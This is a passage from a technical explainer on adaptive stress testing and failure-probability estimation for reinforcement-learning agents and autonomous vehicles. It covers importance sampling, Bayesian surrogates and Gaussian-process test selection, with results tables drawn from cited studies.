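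Training the predictor was difficult because the agents rarely failed. A simulated humanoid that had learned to stand fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so its own falls gave the predictor almost no training data. Uesato's group used records from earlier in the humanoid's training, when it fell more often. This approach assumes that the weaker versions fell in similar ways to the final one.

To search for a failure, the program drew 10,000 random starting poses, or 1,000 track shapes for a simulated racing car, and tested the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure probability, it sampled starting conditions from

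$$q(x) \propto \sqrt{f(x)}\;p(x), \qquad \hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,C_i ,$$

where $p(x)$ is the normal distribution of starts and $C_i$ is 1 if run $i$ failed and 0 otherwise. The square root gives the least variable estimate if $f$ is exactly right. These are the median costs of finding a failure across five agents, and the costs of an estimate that is within a factor of three of the truth 95 per cent of the time:

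| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a failure, racing car | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes | 198 times |
| Find a failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the risk, racing car | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the risk, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The savings are much smaller for estimation than for search, because the tester needs to sample every kind of failure for an estimate, while one example is enough for a search. Nothing guarantees that the starting conditions the search ranks as riskiest are actually dangerous. A poor predictor makes estimation less efficient but doesn't bias the result, as long as $f$ never gets too close to zero. With a limited number of runs, though, the estimate will often be too low if the predictor rates a dangerous start as safe, because the test hardly ever samples that start.

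The same correction can work for an adversary that acts throughout a run. Lipkis and Agogino sampled from a mixture of the normal disturbances and a version of them shifted towards the ones a trained stress-testing policy would choose. On a simple runway problem with a known failure probability of $4.0 \times 10^{-13}$, ten million samples gave an estimate of $3.3 \times 10^{-13}$, with a standard error of $1.4 \times 10^{-13}$. Random testing would take about 2.5 trillion runs, on average, to produce one failure.

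Weighting doesn't help directly if the adversary finds no failures, because the estimate is then zero however many dangerous conditions the test missed. Mixing adversarial and ordinary runs solves this. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates how often language models make rare errors, uses such a mixture to keep the weights bounded. If each run has a probability $\lambda$ of following the ordinary disturbance model from start to finish, it fails with probability at least $\lambda p$. After $n$ runs without a failure, the upper bound on $p$ is therefore about $3/(\lambda n)$, even if the adversary keeps learning. With $\lambda = 0.2$, an engineer needs 15,000 runs for a bound of 0.1 per cent, and nearly all of that guarantee comes from the 3,000 or so ordinary runs.

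The mixture needs to apply to whole runs. If the program instead chose between ordinary and adversarial disturbances separately at each of 50 steps, with equal probability, a fully ordinary run would occur about once in $10^{15}$ attempts.

### Bayesian surrogates in a parking task

*Surrogate Reloaded* (Montero González, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, tested whether a Bayesian failure predictor finds more failures than an ordinary one. It used a simulated car trained to park by reinforcement learning. A surrogate network, standing in for the slow simulation, predicted from the starting layout whether the car would crash or run out of time. A genetic algorithm then altered the layouts to raise the predicted probability of failure. The thesis replaced the surrogate in an existing tool with a Bayesian neural network.

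Over 50 runs of the search, the Bayesian surrogate led to an average of 19.14 failures per run, compared with 14.98 for the ordinary network. This is 27.8 per cent more, and the failures were also more varied. As a predictor on held-out data, however, the Bayesian network was hardly better:

| Measure on held-out data | Ordinary network | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of predicted failures that were real) | 11.0% | 19.1% |
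| Recall (share of real failures it predicted) | 47.7% | 30.6% |
| F1 score (combines precision and recall) | 0.178 | 0.191 |
| AUC (how well it ranks failures above successes) | 0.697 | 0.703 |

The differences in F1 and AUC were not statistically significant (p = 0.069 and 0.5). The higher precision probably explains why the search improved, since a search runs only the layouts that look dangerous. But the network missed more than two thirds of the real failures, so its prediction that a layout was safe would be a poor reason to stop searching.

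The result also provides little evidence about uncertainty itself, because the search used the predicted probability of failure, not the spread of the Bayesian predictions. Montero González chose the network from 144 configurations, partly by how many failures it found, and compared it with the original network as its developers had trained it. Of the ten Bayesian configurations tried in the search, only two beat the ordinary network's average.

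### When a predictor chooses its own training data

Updating a surrogate during the test can adapt it to the system under test, but it can also end the search for failures that the surrogate doesn't predict. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*. They trained a failure predictor on one set of agents and then updated it while testing another. They chose a fixed share of the tests at random and drew the rest only from states with a predicted failure probability above one half.

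With 20 per cent random tests, the predictor's average precision, a score that covers all thresholds, rose by 93, 397 and 47 per cent in three tasks over 150,000 tests. The share of real failures that it recognised at the one-half threshold depended strongly on the amount of random testing:

| Task | Before the test | No random tests | 20% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three predators chasing prey | 55.5% | 10.0% | 24.0% | 42.2% |
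| Three agents sharing a space | 36.8% | 39.6% | 51.4% | 67.1% |
| Two-legged robot on rough ground | 41.1% | 4.5% | 27.0% | 44.7% |

Without random tests, the predictor ended up recognising only a tenth of the failures in the chase and fewer than a twentieth with the robot. Meanwhile, its precision in the chase rose from 6 to 35 per cent, so someone watching only the tests it chose would have thought it was improving. An adversary that follows its own Q-values has the same problem.

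### Using confidence to choose the next test

The adversary's confidence is still worth measuring if the engineer uses it to direct tests and not to certify the car. If the posterior is wide in a region that the adversary has tested well, the engineer wastes some simulation time. A narrow posterior in an untested region is more serious because the engineer loses a useful warning. Ordinary random runs can still reach that region, though, so confidence is dangerous mainly when the engineer uses it to replace those runs.

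Uesato's humanoid predictor already used a simple version of this idea. It compared each starting pose with similar poses in its records, and if there were none, its predicted probability of a fall moved towards 50 per cent. Because the agent fell only once in 110,000 episodes, this made unfamiliar poses a very high priority for testing.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, developed the idea furthest. They fit a Gaussian process to the results of the tests so far, which gives a predicted failure probability and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma(x)$ for every possible test $x$. One of their three rules for choosing the next test maximises

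$$\hat\sigma(x)\,p(x)^{1/(\alpha t)},$$

where $p(x)$ is how likely the conditions are in operation, $t$ counts the rounds of testing, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the influence of $p(x)$ fades. Suppose that one condition has a standard deviation of 0.4 and a likelihood of 0.001, while another has 0.1 and 0.1. With an exponent of 1, the scores are 0.0004 and 0.01, so the program tests the common condition first. Once the exponent has fallen to 0.1, the scores are about 0.20 and 0.08, and the rare, uncertain condition comes first. The other two rules refine the boundary between failure and success and sample the regions where the model predicts failure.

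Moss and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft, to supplement the aircraft's certification process with the US Federal Aviation Administration. On test problems, the method gave a more accurate estimate than the alternatives with orders of magnitude fewer samples. However, the final estimate comes from the Gaussian process, so it leaves out any failure region that the Gaussian process has smoothed over.

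The runway problem also had only two inputs, the aircraft's angle of approach and its distance from the runway, whereas the pedestrian adversary chooses six numbers at every step. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test driving systems, practitioners said they already use related methods to estimate failure probabilities, and named scenes with many dimensions as a key limitation.

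Parashar and colleagues handle larger scenes by measuring novelty from the tests themselves. Their program groups past tests into clusters and favours new ones that lie far from every cluster or between two of them. It then picks the tests with a high predicted severity. On one task, they looked for scenes in which a car's vision system missed other vehicles, and compared the full method with versions that used only one of the two criteria:

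| How the program chose tests | Failures | Severe failures | Spread of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and predicted severity | 24% | 3% | 0.78 |
| Novelty only | 11% | 2% | 0.91 |
| Predicted severity only | 32% | 1% | 0.48 |

Choosing tests by novelty alone found the most widely spread failures but the fewest of them, because many unfamiliar scenes are harmless. Choosing by predicted severity alone found the most failures, but they were more alike and fewer were severe. Across its tasks, the full method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. On a real four-legged robot, with a limit of 30 tests, about 20 per cent of the full method's tests produced severe failures, while the rival method found none. This comparison used only two random seeds.

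An engineer could use a Bayesian adversary in the crosswalk scene in much the same way. The engineer would use the spread of the Q-values to choose which starting positions and movements the adversary tries next, giving priority to those common among real pedestrians. A separate batch of 3,000 random crossings, chosen without the adversary, would provide the bound on the failure probability.
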